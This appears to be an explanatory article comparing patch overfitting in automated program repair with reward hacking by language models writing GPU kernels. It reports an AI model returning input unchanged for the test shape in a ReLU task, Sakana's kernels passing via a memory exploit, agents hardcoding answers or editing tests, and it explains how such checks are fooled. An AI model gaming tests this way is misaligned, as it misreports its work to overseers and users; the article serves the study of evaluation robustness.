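# Patch overfitting in program repair and reward hacking in AI-written GPU kernels

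## How program repair and kernel training accept code by tests

Automated program repair tools try to fix bugs without a programmer by repeatedly changing a faulty program until it passes its tests. In the younger field of kernel generation, a large language model writes GPU kernels, which are small programs that run one computation in parallel on a graphics processor. Both fields produce more code than people want to read, so an automatic check decides what to accept. Code can pass this check and still be wrong. Repair researchers have documented the problem since 2015 and call it patch overfitting. People who train kernel-writing models encounter it as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

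Two programs written more than a decade apart show how similar the failures can be. The older is a patch for PHP, the interpreter for the web programming language of that name. Version 5.2.1 had a security hole in the routine that replaces a single character throughout a string. If the string and the replacement were long enough, the calculation of the new length overflowed, and an attacker could run their own code. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg* (2012), gave their repair tool this bug, one test that contained the attack, and three tests of ordinary features such as loops and string splitting. The tool found a patch that passed all four tests by disabling single-character replacement, so a script that tries to replace every "a" in a text gets the text back unchanged. Le Goues and colleagues considered this acceptable because disabling a feature is often a legitimate response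 to an attack, but they granted that it could do harm in other settings.

The newer program is supposed to compute ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It comes from *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on writing fast GPU versions of standard computations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that checks whether the input array is 4,096 by 393,216, the shape in the task description. If it is, the code returns the array unchanged; otherwise, it runs a proper ReLU kernel. The test inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the code passed, at a measured 374 times the speed of the standard implementation.

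### The repair loop

GenProg, the tool that produced the PHP patch, does generate-and-validate repair. It generates many candidate changes and keeps one that passes the available tests. It starts from the source code of a C program, one test that fails because of the bug, and a few tests that pass, between two and six for most programs in the 2012 experiments. The passing tests are needed because the failing test is easy to satisfy on its own. Le Goues and colleagues give the example of a small web server that crashes when a request states a negative length. A version that ignores every request no longer crashes, so another test has to fetch a page and compare it with the correct one.

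GenProg begins with fault localisation, which narrows down where to edit. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It then gives statements weights that determine how likely it is to change them. Statements that only the failing test executes get a weight of 1, while those that a passing test also executes get 0.01 or 0, depending on the setting. GenProg does not change statements that the failing test never executes.

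A change deletes the statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two. GenProg takes every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program missing a check in one place probably has it in another. This was true of the web server, where a different function handled the length properly, and GenProg's patch sends the request's data through that function.

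GenProg works on 40 variants at a time and gives each one a fitness score, a weighted count of passed tests:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (originally failing tests that now pass)

A variant that does not compile scores zero. For a program with five passing tests and one failing test, the unrepaired version scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A variant that removes the bug but breaks the other five tests scores 10, twice the original's score, so it has a good chance of becoming a parent of the next generation. The search then swaps parts of the parents' edits, mutates the results, and tests them again.

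The loop stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. Because random search accumulates irrelevant edits, a last step removes from the passing variant every edit that doesn't affect any test result. In 100 trials on each of 16 programs, about 77 percent produced a repair, and a successful search took six minutes on average.

The fitness score guides the search less than the formula suggests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) notes that most bugs in GenProg's later benchmark come with a single failing test. The unrepaired program already passes all the others, so there is no intermediate score to show that the search is getting closer to a repair. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes a simpler tool, under the name TrpAutoRepair,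 that doesn't use a genetic algorithm. It tries single edits at random and drops a candidate at the first failed test. Its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg.

The tools in this family share the acceptance step, which has stayed in use longer than GenProg's search method. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes today's repair tools, including those that use neural networks to propose the change, as still locating the fault, generating a patch and then validating it against the available tests.

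### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair as a set of changes that makes the program pass its tests. Under that definition, a patch that passes the tests counts as a repair even if it fails on other inputs. Qi and colleagues distinguished *plausible* patches, which pass every test used to accept them, from *correct* patches, which also do what the program is meant to do on untested inputs. A plausible patch that is not correct *overfits* the tests. Repair researchers borrowed the term from machine learning, where a model overfits if it fits its training data but fails on new data. The PHP patch overfits because scripts often replace single characters, though it may be defensible as an emergency measure.

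It is not always obvious what a program is "meant to do". The *ComPass* paper uses a common standard, under which a patch is correct if it has the same meaning as the fix the developers intended. This standard can be too strict, as with GenProg's patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server. The patch deletes a loop that reads long message tags, so the server can handle just 127 different tags, but only about 30 exist. Le Goues and colleagues concede that a more natural fix would keep the long tags. A strict comparison with such a fix would count the patch as wrong, although no valid request can reveal the difference. The patch is correct if correctness is defined by behavior on valid inputs. That definition is also easier to apply to kernels, which have no developer's fix to compare with.

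A computer cannot check either definition directly. Smith and colleagues made overfitting measurable by giving each program two independent test suites. The repair tool uses one suite, and the researchers hold out the other. A patch overfits if it passes every test in the first suite but fails a held-out test. Failing a held-out test proves the patch wrong, provided the test is correct, but passing them all does not prove it right, because both suites may miss an input on which the patch fails.

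### How KernelBench checks a kernel

A neural network is mostly arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. PyTorch, a widely used library for building such networks, provides a ready-made kernel for each common operation. A custom kernel can often run faster, for example by merging several operations into one so that intermediate results don't have to be written to the GPU's memory and read back. The best design depends heavily on the size of the arrays, and good kernels often have that size built in. The shape comparison in GPT-5.5's ReLU code would therefore not be suspicious in itself.

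*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks of this kind: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. Each task has a slow but trusted PyTorch program, called the reference implementation, and a function that generates its inputs. The language model receives both and must return a faster program that computes the same thing. It writes the surrounding Python code as well as the kernel.

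To check a replacement program, the benchmark runs it and the reference on random inputs of the prescribed shape and compares the outputs. It does this five times, with new random values but the same shape. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a later implementation of the benchmark, states that a kernel must pass all five trials. After three warm-up runs, the benchmark times 100 runs of each program and reports the ratio of the average times as the speedup.

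Ouyang and colleagues defend using five inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels, which they ran on five inputs and then on 100. Fifty kernels were right on every input in both rounds. Nineteen returned wrong values on every input in both rounds, and the other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so testing on 100 inputs instead of five changed no verdict. This is good evidence that five draws are enough, but the experiment did not test the choice of distribution, which matters because GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, for example, would pass a million inputs if they were all between 0 and 1.

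Each task specifies its own input distribution. *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab about a revision of its benchmark, gives the standard normal distribution as the default. Half of all numbers drawn from it are negative, so the ReLU shortcut would have failed at once. The ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues at Meta reproduce instead draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and this difference of one function name in the task file made the exploit possible.

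### Tolerance

Comparing two outputs takes some care, because a correct kernel rarely reproduces the reference to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a parallel program adds in a different order from a sequential one. Kernel tests therefore accept small differences. The usual rule, which *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) sets out in a survey of testing practice, applies to every number in the output:

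|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

Here atol is an absolute allowance and rtol is an allowance relative to the size of the right answer. If both are 10⁻² and the right answer is 2, the check accepts anything within 0.03 of it. If the right answer is 0.005, the check accepts anything within about 0.01 of it, including zero. With both allowances at 10⁻⁴, the margins shrink to 0.0003 and about 0.0001, so the check rejects zero in the second case.

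KernelBench's tolerance seems to depend on the version. The evidence suggests that the 2025 benchmark used 10⁻². *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a code-optimising system, reports tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ for its own tests. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) is consistent with this. For that study, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, dropped all tasks whose outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, reasoning that rounding errors would swamp the result. By July 2026, the *KernelBench-Verified* paper gives 10⁻⁴ as the default. The most likely explanation is that the maintainers tightened the value after the version that the FM Agent team used. Correctness rates from different years are hard to compare unless the tolerances are reported.

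The Meta researchers chose a tolerance of 10⁻³ for ordinary single-precision numbers because rounding errors in long sums can exceed the stricter limit of 10⁻⁴. The error in a sum of N terms grows roughly with the square root of N. Single-precision numbers near 1 lie about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a sum of a million terms is off by around 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and a chain of such sums can be off by 6 × 10⁻⁴. When the researchers applied the stricter limit, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99 to 83 percent, which they attribute to legitimate kernels with long sums failing the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, stayed at 83 percent under both settings, so GPT-5.5 leads only under the looser one.

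A strict tolerance rejects correct kernels, but loosening it lets wrong ones pass. *Beyond atol and rtol* traces the history of 11 open-source kernel libraries and finds that tolerances tend to widen over time. It cites a proposal to replace an absolute tolerance of 100 in some tests for AMD's aiter library. PyTorch's testing function allows a relative error of only 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, far less than any of the KernelBench values.

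### Verifiable rewards

The check that a benchmark uses to measure a model can also be used to train one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, the reward often comes from human judgements. A *verifiable reward* instead comes from running a check on the output, such as a set of tests. Kernels are well suited to this kind of reward. *KernelBench*, the post in which Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab introduced the benchmark, argues that a program can measure both correctness and speed without human help.

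A reward for kernels has to combine the two. In its simplest form it could look like this:

- if the kernel fails on any test input, the reward is 0;
- if it passes on all of them, the reward is the speedup, the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

KernelBench's metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. With p = 0, it measures correctness alone. Ouyang and colleagues suggest values of p below 1 for training, because PyTorch's built-in kernels are so good that reaching even a fraction of their speed is hard.

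GenProg has no counterpart to the speed term. A repair tool gains nothing by deleting more code than necessary, and deletion is just one of the easier ways to pass the tests. Skipping work in a kernel, however, directly raises the reward. A real ReLU kernel has to read and write 1.6 billion numbers for the array in the task, and the GPU's memory limits how fast it can do so. Code that returns the array untouched is not bound by this limit. GPT-5.5 wrote its shortcut during an evaluation, not during training, but a training run with the reward above would have scored the shortcut higher than any real ReLU kernel.

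The parts of the two systems line up as follows.

| Part | Program repair (GenProg) | Kernel training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An edited copy of the faulty program | A new kernel with the code that calls it |
| Source of candidates | Deleted, copied and swapped statements | Samples from a language model |
| Test suite | One failing test and usually two to six passing ones | A few random inputs at one fixed shape |
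| Test oracle (supplies the right answers) | Expected results, written for each test | The reference implementation, which gives an answer for any input |
| Selection rule | Weighted count of passed tests; stop when all pass | Agreement within the tolerance, then more reward for more speed |
| What remains afterwards | One short patch | A changed model |

Correct outputs are easier to obtain for kernels than for program repair, because a kernel has a reference implementation to serve as an oracle. Anyone who doubts a kernel can run the reference on a new input and know the right answer to within the reference's rounding error. A buggy program can't serve as an oracle for its own repair, because it gives the wrong answer on the inputs that trigger the bug. Qi and colleagues remark that the easiest way to learn the right output for such an input may be to fix the bug by hand and run the fixed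 program, which would make the repair tool unnecessary.

The last row favours repair. GenProg's patches averaged five lines after trimming, so a developer can read one before using it. A training run changes how a model behaves, and deleting a wrong kernel that earned a high reward does not undo its effect on the model.

### Missing inputs and weak proxies

Wrong code can pass an acceptance check when the tests leave out an input on which the code fails. The PHP patch and the ReLU kernel both passed this way. The checks correctly compared real outputs with right answers, but only on inputs that could not expose the fault. In the typical repair case, according to Qi and colleagues, the failing test is the only one that exercises a feature, and a patch can pass the whole suite by removing that feature. They add that such a suite may be good enough for human developers. A person fixing a bug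 in string replacement knows without a test that string replacement should still work afterwards.

Wrong code can also pass when a check tests for some sign of correct behaviour instead of examining the output. Qi and colleagues call such a check a *weak proxy*. They found examples in the test scripts behind GenProg's reported successes, and many of those successes did not hold up when they audited them. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0, which conventionally signals success. A patched program could therefore pass even if it wrote a corrupted image or none at all.

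In the same benchmark, a patch could pass the PHP tests by crashing the interpreter. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and the benchmark ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could stop the test script from working. The benchmark read only the upper part of the script's exit status, which is zero after a crash, and treated zero as success.

Kernel checks have had similar faults. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that some kernels compute nothing and still pass, because the benchmark reads their output from memory that still holds the reference implementation's correct answer. The check then compares the reference with itself. Other kernels do their work in one GPU queue while the benchmark times another, so they appear to finish almost instantly. Their answers may be right, but the measured speed is wrong. The lab also lists programs that call PyTorch's own routines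 instead of a custom kernel. These can be correct on every input, but they defeat the purpose of the exercise.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. More varied inputs would expose the ReLU kernel, and a single negative number is enough. They would not expose the empty kernel, because the reference leaves the correct answer in memory for each new input, and more images would not expose a script that ignores the image. Catching those cases requires fixing the check itself, but the ReLU kernel would still pass.

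A loose tolerance falls between the two. The check examines the output, but if all the correct answers for a task lie within 0.01 of zero, a tolerance of 0.01 accepts a kernel that returns only zeros. Testing more inputs from the same task does not help. The solution is either to tighten the tolerance or, as METR chose to do, to remove the task.

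## What inspection of accepted repairs and kernels found

Qi and colleagues found GenProg's weak proxies while auditing three repair tools. GenProg's developers had reported in 2012 that a newer version of the tool fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, including PHP, Python and the compression program gzip. The developers of AE, which searches the possible patches in an adaptive order, reported fixing 54 of the same 105. RSRepair, the random-search tool that Smith and colleagues call TrpAutoRepair, reportedly fixed all 24 of the defects it was tried on, which came from GenProg's list of successes. Other researchers later compared and refined these tools, but Qi and colleagues found no paper that systematically checked whether the patches were correct. They could check the patches themselves because the developers had released them along with the test scripts.

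### Repairs that failed their own tests

Qi and colleagues began their audit by repeating a check the tools should already have done. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the original test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. All of GenProg's 414 patches should have passed, but only 110 did. GenProg often found several patches for one defect, yet for 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed defects, none passed.

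The weak proxies led GenProg to accept incorrect patches. Of the 155 patches it accepted for libtiff alone, 137 gave wrong output. The slides for Qi and colleagues' conference talk show an accepted PHP patch that amounts to replacing the whole interpreter with a program that immediately exits with code 0.

They then read the plausible patches in context to see whether they were correct. Very few were.

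| Tool | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (described below) | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The RSRepair row covers only the first five patches for each defect, so it may miss a correct one. Otherwise the verdicts are hard to dispute, because for every wrong patch Qi and colleagues had a test that the patch fails and the developers' own fix passes.

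The benchmark was harsher than its name suggests because 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate feature changes, which the tool had to guess from a test. But the low share of correct patches isn't unique to this benchmark. Qi and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches from GenProg and two other tools were undoubtedly correct.

### Repair by deletion

Reading the patches also showed that most of the plausible ones had the same effect as a single deletion. They removed one statement or block, or inserted a return or exit that skipped the code after it. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Some of these patches looked more complicated, which may be why earlier researchers had missed the pattern.

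Some of the deletions were dangerous. Libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow, and the test suite contained an input that set it off wrongly but no input that actually overflowed. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole, known since 2006, through which a remote attacker could run code on the machine. A patched gzip could no longer decompress ordinary files. Other deletions were fairly harmless, such as one that let the web server lighttpd start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

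Qi and colleagues then built a tool, Kali, that can do nothing but remove functionality. It ranks the statements most likely to be involved in the defect, takes the top 500 and tries three kinds of change in a fixed order:

1. force the condition of an if statement to be always true or always false;
2. insert a return before the statement, so that the rest of the function doesn't run;
3. delete the statement.

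Kali accepts a patch that gives the right output on every test. When it found one, it had fewer than 1,700 candidates to consider and usually needed tens of minutes. The older tools seem to have had tens of thousands of candidates. Kali also searches the whole program, while GenProg needs a developer to name the file that contains the bug.

As the table shows, Kali did at least as well as all three, which makes it a kind of control experiment. If a tool that only deletes code matches one that also copies, swaps and recombines statements, the extra operations contributed almost nothing on these defects. Kali's three correct patches fixed defects where removing code happened to be right, and in two of them the developers had also only deleted an if statement. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they think its patches are useful as pointers to where a fix belongs, because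 they often change the same line that the developer later changed.

### Rerunning GenProg with better tests

Stronger tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds wherever it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added one more test for each of these defects, GenProg found no patches.

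They suggest that GenProg's search space, which contains only rearrangements of existing statements, may not include correct patches for these defects. Or the space may include them, but the fitness score gives the search too little guidance to reach them.

The evidence favours the limited search space as the explanation. The search space of SPR, a later tool by two of the same researchers, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. GenProg had already fixed two defects correctly, so a better search could have fixed very few more, at least among defects with a known short fix. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, which found that only 3 to 17 percent could have been built from existing lines.

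This result probably does not apply to kernels in the same way. A language model can write any program, and many of the kernels that Ouyang and colleagues tested were correct. When a better test rejects a bad kernel, a correct one usually exists for the search to find, though it may be much slower.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a kernel-writing system that resembles GenProg more closely than a training run does. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model rewrites the PyTorch reference as a plain function, then translates that function into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong results, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again.

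An evolutionary search then starts from a working kernel. In each of ten generations, a group of language models proposes four new kernels. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. Sometimes it also includes an instruction to combine the strengths of several kernels, much as GenProg combines the edits of two parents. The search improves the pool of kernels without changing the models' weights, and only kernels that pass the check enter the pool.

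The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those. In its headline, Sakana promised much larger speedups, of 10 to 100 times, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the technology site Hackster. On the project page, Lange and colleagues report speedups of 381 times for instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of an image, and 147 times for multiplying lower-triangular matrices. They also released a "verified" archive of about 30,000 kernels, labelled 17,481 of them correct, and suggested using the archive to train other models.

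Outsiders who ran the kernels could not confirm the speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, credits a single Twitter user who looked through some of the code with finding the problem. Within days, Sakana conceded that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check. This was probably the exploit described earlier, in which an empty kernel returns the reference's answer because it is still in memory.

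Sakana said in its public statement, quoted in the Hackster article, that the exploit worked "in a number of cases". In the revised report, Lange and colleagues write "in a small percentage of cases" and add that they have since hardened the check. Even a small percentage could include all the kernels with the largest speedups. The charts in the revised report show speedups of about 4 on instance normalisation and at most 4.5 on lower-triangular matrices, so the exploit probably explains most of the earlier figures of 381 and 147.

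### Correct kernels for broken tasks

Lange and colleagues also state in the revised report that they checked their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for trivial or exploitative code. They still list a speedup of 84 on a KernelBench task. A few months later, their own paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used that task as an example of a worthless task.

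The reference code for this task runs a three-dimensional convolution, averages the result over its channels, adds a constant, and applies softmax, tanh and a scaling factor. Softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The averaging leaves only one number in each list, so its share is always 1. The output is therefore the same number at every position, whatever the input.

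The team's newer system wrote a kernel that fills in this number and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code still contains the whole convolution in six nested loops, which a reader skimming the code will see, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can leave it out. Because the fault lies in the task, the kernel gives the right answer for every input, and no correctness test can catch it.

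Their other example is a kernel that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one 51 times as fast as the reference. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales each row of the other matrix, but the reference performs the full matrix multiplication, so the speedup mostly reflects the reference's inefficiency. Lange and colleagues call this kernel "cheating" too, which seems unfair, since an optimiser is supposed to replace wasteful methods with better ones.

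The same kernel has a fault that they don't discuss. It processes columns in blocks of 128. According to a comment in the code, it writes only inside the array, but it actually writes a zero for each position past the end of a row. If the number of columns isn't a multiple of 128, these zeros go into the next row, where they can overwrite correct results. KernelBench tests only one shape, and its number of columns is evidently a multiple of 128, so the kernel passed.

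The team filtered KernelBench's 200 smaller tasks to find more broken ones. They dropped tasks with near-zero outputs, as METR had done, and tasks whose outputs varied too little or hardly changed with the input. These filters identify tasks that a trivial program could pass, roughly as Kali did for repair. The team also asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to flag reference implementations that were inefficient or did redundant work. They excluded nearly 90 tasks in all, including all four of the short operation sequences that the February report had highlighted. Without these tasks, the newer system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

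About 60 of the kernels were excluded only because the language model rated the reference as poor, and a kernel that beats a poor reference can still be correct. The drop therefore doesn't mean that half the speed came from wrong kernels. The lower figure is still the better estimate of what a user would gain, because a competent programmer would have fixed the wasteful PyTorch code first.

### What robust-kbench changed

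The later paper also introduces a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and several sets of initial network weights. It measures running time in more than one way, and its tasks come from networks that people use, such as the Llama language model. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the weights. On these tasks, backward kernels gained less than forward kernels, the best of which were about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, far below the earlier figure of 381.

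Testing a kernel on several input shapes helps catch wrong answers, but the search still optimised speed for one shape. Lange and colleagues timed the finished kernels on other shapes. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their speed advantage on these shapes, while those for a block of the image network ResNet kept it. A kernel can therefore overfit in speed while still giving correct answers, which has no parallel in program repair.

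The team also automated part of the inspection. Three language-model verifiers check each proposed kernel before it reaches a GPU, one for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for numerical errors. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, they were right 82, 80 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The four proposals with the best verdicts out of every eight go on to the real tests. This raised the share of valid forward kernels among those tested from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. Verifiers this accurate save GPU time but could not replace the tests, and they were weakest on numerical errors, the category closest to overfitting.

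### How far human judges agree

People who read code tend to find only the kind of problem they are looking for. In 2012 Fry, Landau and Weimer asked developers to do maintenance tasks on GenProg's patches and concluded that the patches were at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that there is no sign that any participant noticed the patches were wrong.

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, measured how well people judge whether a patch is correct. They recruited 35 professional developers to assess 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the original programmers' fix and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the two were equivalent. All five gave the same answer for 118 patches, or 62 percent. A majority agreed on 187, judging 152 wrong and 35 correct.

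Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority and asked them to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's view. The other three stood by their answers, one because the two patches seemed intended to do similar things despite a difference in the code.

In most repair papers, however, the people who judge the patches also built the tool. Le and colleagues compared the published labels of three such research groups with the developers' majority verdicts and found that 89 percent matched. They call these labels fairly reliable, but the 89 percent overstates their reliability, because most of the patches were wrong and the groups usually recognised this. The developers rejected 10 of the 43 patches that the groups had labelled correct, nearly a quarter, and accepted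 only two that the groups had labelled wrong. A repair tool's headline result is its number of correct patches, so most of these errors inflate that result.

The majority of an independent panel can misjudge a patch. Three repair tools produced the same patch for Chart-3, a bug in a Java charting library. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that outside experts classed the patch as overfitting and that analysts later agreed it was correct. Le and colleagues' data include a patch for this bug, apparently the same one, which their developers rejected.

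Automatic labelling missed most of the wrong patches in a study by Le and colleagues. They ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, which look for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behave differently. DiffTGen exposed 27 wrong patches and Randoop 31, about a fifth each, and together they exposed 51. The developers who judged the patches had also rejected, by majority, every patch that either tool flagged. If a patch counts as correct whenever DiffTGen finds nothing, the resulting labels agree with the developers' labels barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of about 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the generators exposed four wrong patches that the research groups had labelled correct or unknown, so Le and colleagues recommend using them alongside human judges.

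A dispute about a kernel should be easier to settle, because people who disagree about whether it is correct for a certain shape can run it and the reference on that shape and compare the outputs. They may still disagree about the tolerance or about whether a shortcut is legitimate, as with the diagonal matrix.

The larger obstacle to manual inspection is the time it takes. In Le and colleagues' study, developers spent up to 35 hours inspecting 189 small patches, or about 11 minutes each. At that rate, inspecting the 17,481 supposedly correct kernels in Sakana's archive would take more than 3,000 hours, and GPU code is harder to read than a five-line patch. Other researchers have instead retested the archive with larger test suites, as a later section describes.

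Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it has patched the known ones, and advises people to inspect any kernel with a high score. It also suggests comparing the measured speed with the hardware's theoretical limits, since a kernel that exceeds them cannot be doing all the work. Test scores don't help reviewers choose which plausible patches to inspect, because all of these patches pass every test.

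Language models may take over more of this reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents ordinary programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. It then checked several detection methods against human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little. However, a stray zero past the end of a row is harder to recognise when reading code than a hardcoded answer.

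## Experiments that judge repaired programs by a second test suite

Running a patch on tests that the repair tool never saw takes seconds, and nobody has to read the patch. It also lets researchers change the tests that guide a repair and measure how the patches change, which inspection doesn't allow. Few programs have two good test suites, but Smith and colleagues found programs that do in a first-year programming course at the University of California, Davis.

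### 998 student bugs

About 200 students wrote six small C programs, including one that returns the median of three numbers and one that counts syllables. The instructor's own versions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked, and each time a grading system showed them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues took 998 different buggy programs from the saved submissions, along with each student's final version.

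Each assignment has two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment's description, dividing the possible inputs into classes and picking one input from each. The second comes mostly from KLEE, a tool that follows the paths through a program with unknowns as inputs and solves for values that lead down each path. Smith and colleagues ran KLEE on the instructor's correct solution and added tests by hand to cover any branches of that solution it missed.

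In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair tried to repair the 778 programs that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. Those tests guided the repair, and KLEE's tests were held out to evaluate the patches. GenProg found a patch for 60 percent of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57 percent. Every patch passed all the tests that guided its repair, but on average GenProg's patches passed only 68.7 percent of the held-out tests and TrpAutoRepair's 72.1 percent. AE's patches passed 64.2 percent.

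These percentages are shares of tests passed, so a patch that fails one test in ten scores 90 percent and is still wrong. For both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, the median patch passed 75 percent of the held-out tests, so at least half of each tool's patches failed at least one test.

### Coverage, starting quality and the author of the tests

Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random samples of 25, 50 and 75 percent of the instructor's tests to see how a weaker guiding suite affects the patches. Patches passed more of KLEE's tests when the tools had more of the instructor's tests to work with. The trend was statistically significant for both tools but explained little of the variation between patches.

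The better a program was before repair, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to break more held-out tests than it fixed. GenProg's patches got slightly better as the quality of the original program rose, but they still broke more tests than they fixed in programs that initially passed less than three quarters of the guiding tests, and they barely improved the rest. These results are discouraging for the repair of mature software, which usually passes nearly all of its tests.

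The largest effect came from swapping the two suites. Patches did much worse when KLEE's tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests judged it. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto et al., 2020), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, reports a held-out pass rate of about 50 percent when KLEE's tests guided the repair and about 80 percent when the instructor's did. The 80 percent figure is higher than the earlier averages, probably because this comparison used only full suites.

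KLEE's tests failed to catch a bad patch to one student's median program. The original program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was the largest, which caused one failure in each test suite. Using KLEE's tests, GenProg added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of KLEE's six tests, with input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passed all six. On the instructor's tests, it returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, and 2 as the median of 8, 6 and 2. Given three different numbers, the patched program is wrong for two of the six possible orders, up from one before the patch.

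With a different random seed, GenProg fixed the same bug by returning the third number in every case the earlier conditions did not handle. Smith and colleagues call this reasonable but object to the program's remaining checks for equal numbers. Those checks are right, since if two of the three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median, and the patch is correct for every input. Both patches passed the same six tests, so the tests could not distinguish the correct patch from the incorrect one.

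KLEE chose inputs that exercise every branch of the correct solution, but a wrong patch has its own branches, which those inputs may barely exercise. In the median task, an instructor who picks inputs from the description covers the different orders of the three numbers because the task is about order. The comparison is imperfect because the suite used to judge patches changed along with the suite used to guide the repair, and the two groups of bugs were not identical. Still, the median example supports the explanation that KLEE's inputs were worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

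This finding matters for kernels because their tests take expected outputs from a reference implementation, just as KLEE's tests took theirs from the instructor's solution. Those expected outputs were always correct, but the repairs still went wrong because of the choice of test inputs.

### Students overfitted too

The students' fixes often passed the instructor's tests but failed some of those generated by KLEE. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' scores and the tools', though the students' varied more. Unlike the tools, the students had read the assignment, and they had never seen the instructor's tests. They knew only how many of those tests their programs passed, but this was apparently enough to steer them towards programs that fit the tests better than the task. The students were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about professional programmers.

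Two proposed remedies for overfitting failed. The first was GenProg's last step, which trims unnecessary edits from a patch. Trimmed and untrimmed patches did equally well on held-out tests, even though a smaller patch seems less likely to special-case particular tests. The second was voting. For bugs with at least three GenProg patches, Smith and colleagues built a program that runs all the patched versions and returns the most common answer. It did no better than a single patch. Voting helped only TrpAutoRepair when it was guided by KLEE's tests, and the gain was negligible. Voting works if the patched versions make different mistakes, but patches for the same bug were too similar.

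### Repair by synthesis

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair edit code more or less at random and then test it, so their overfitting might come from the search. Synthesis-based tools instead use the tests to construct the edit. Angelix, the best known of these tools at the time, picks a suspicious expression in the program, works out which values it would need to take for the tests to pass, and constructs a new expression that takes those values.

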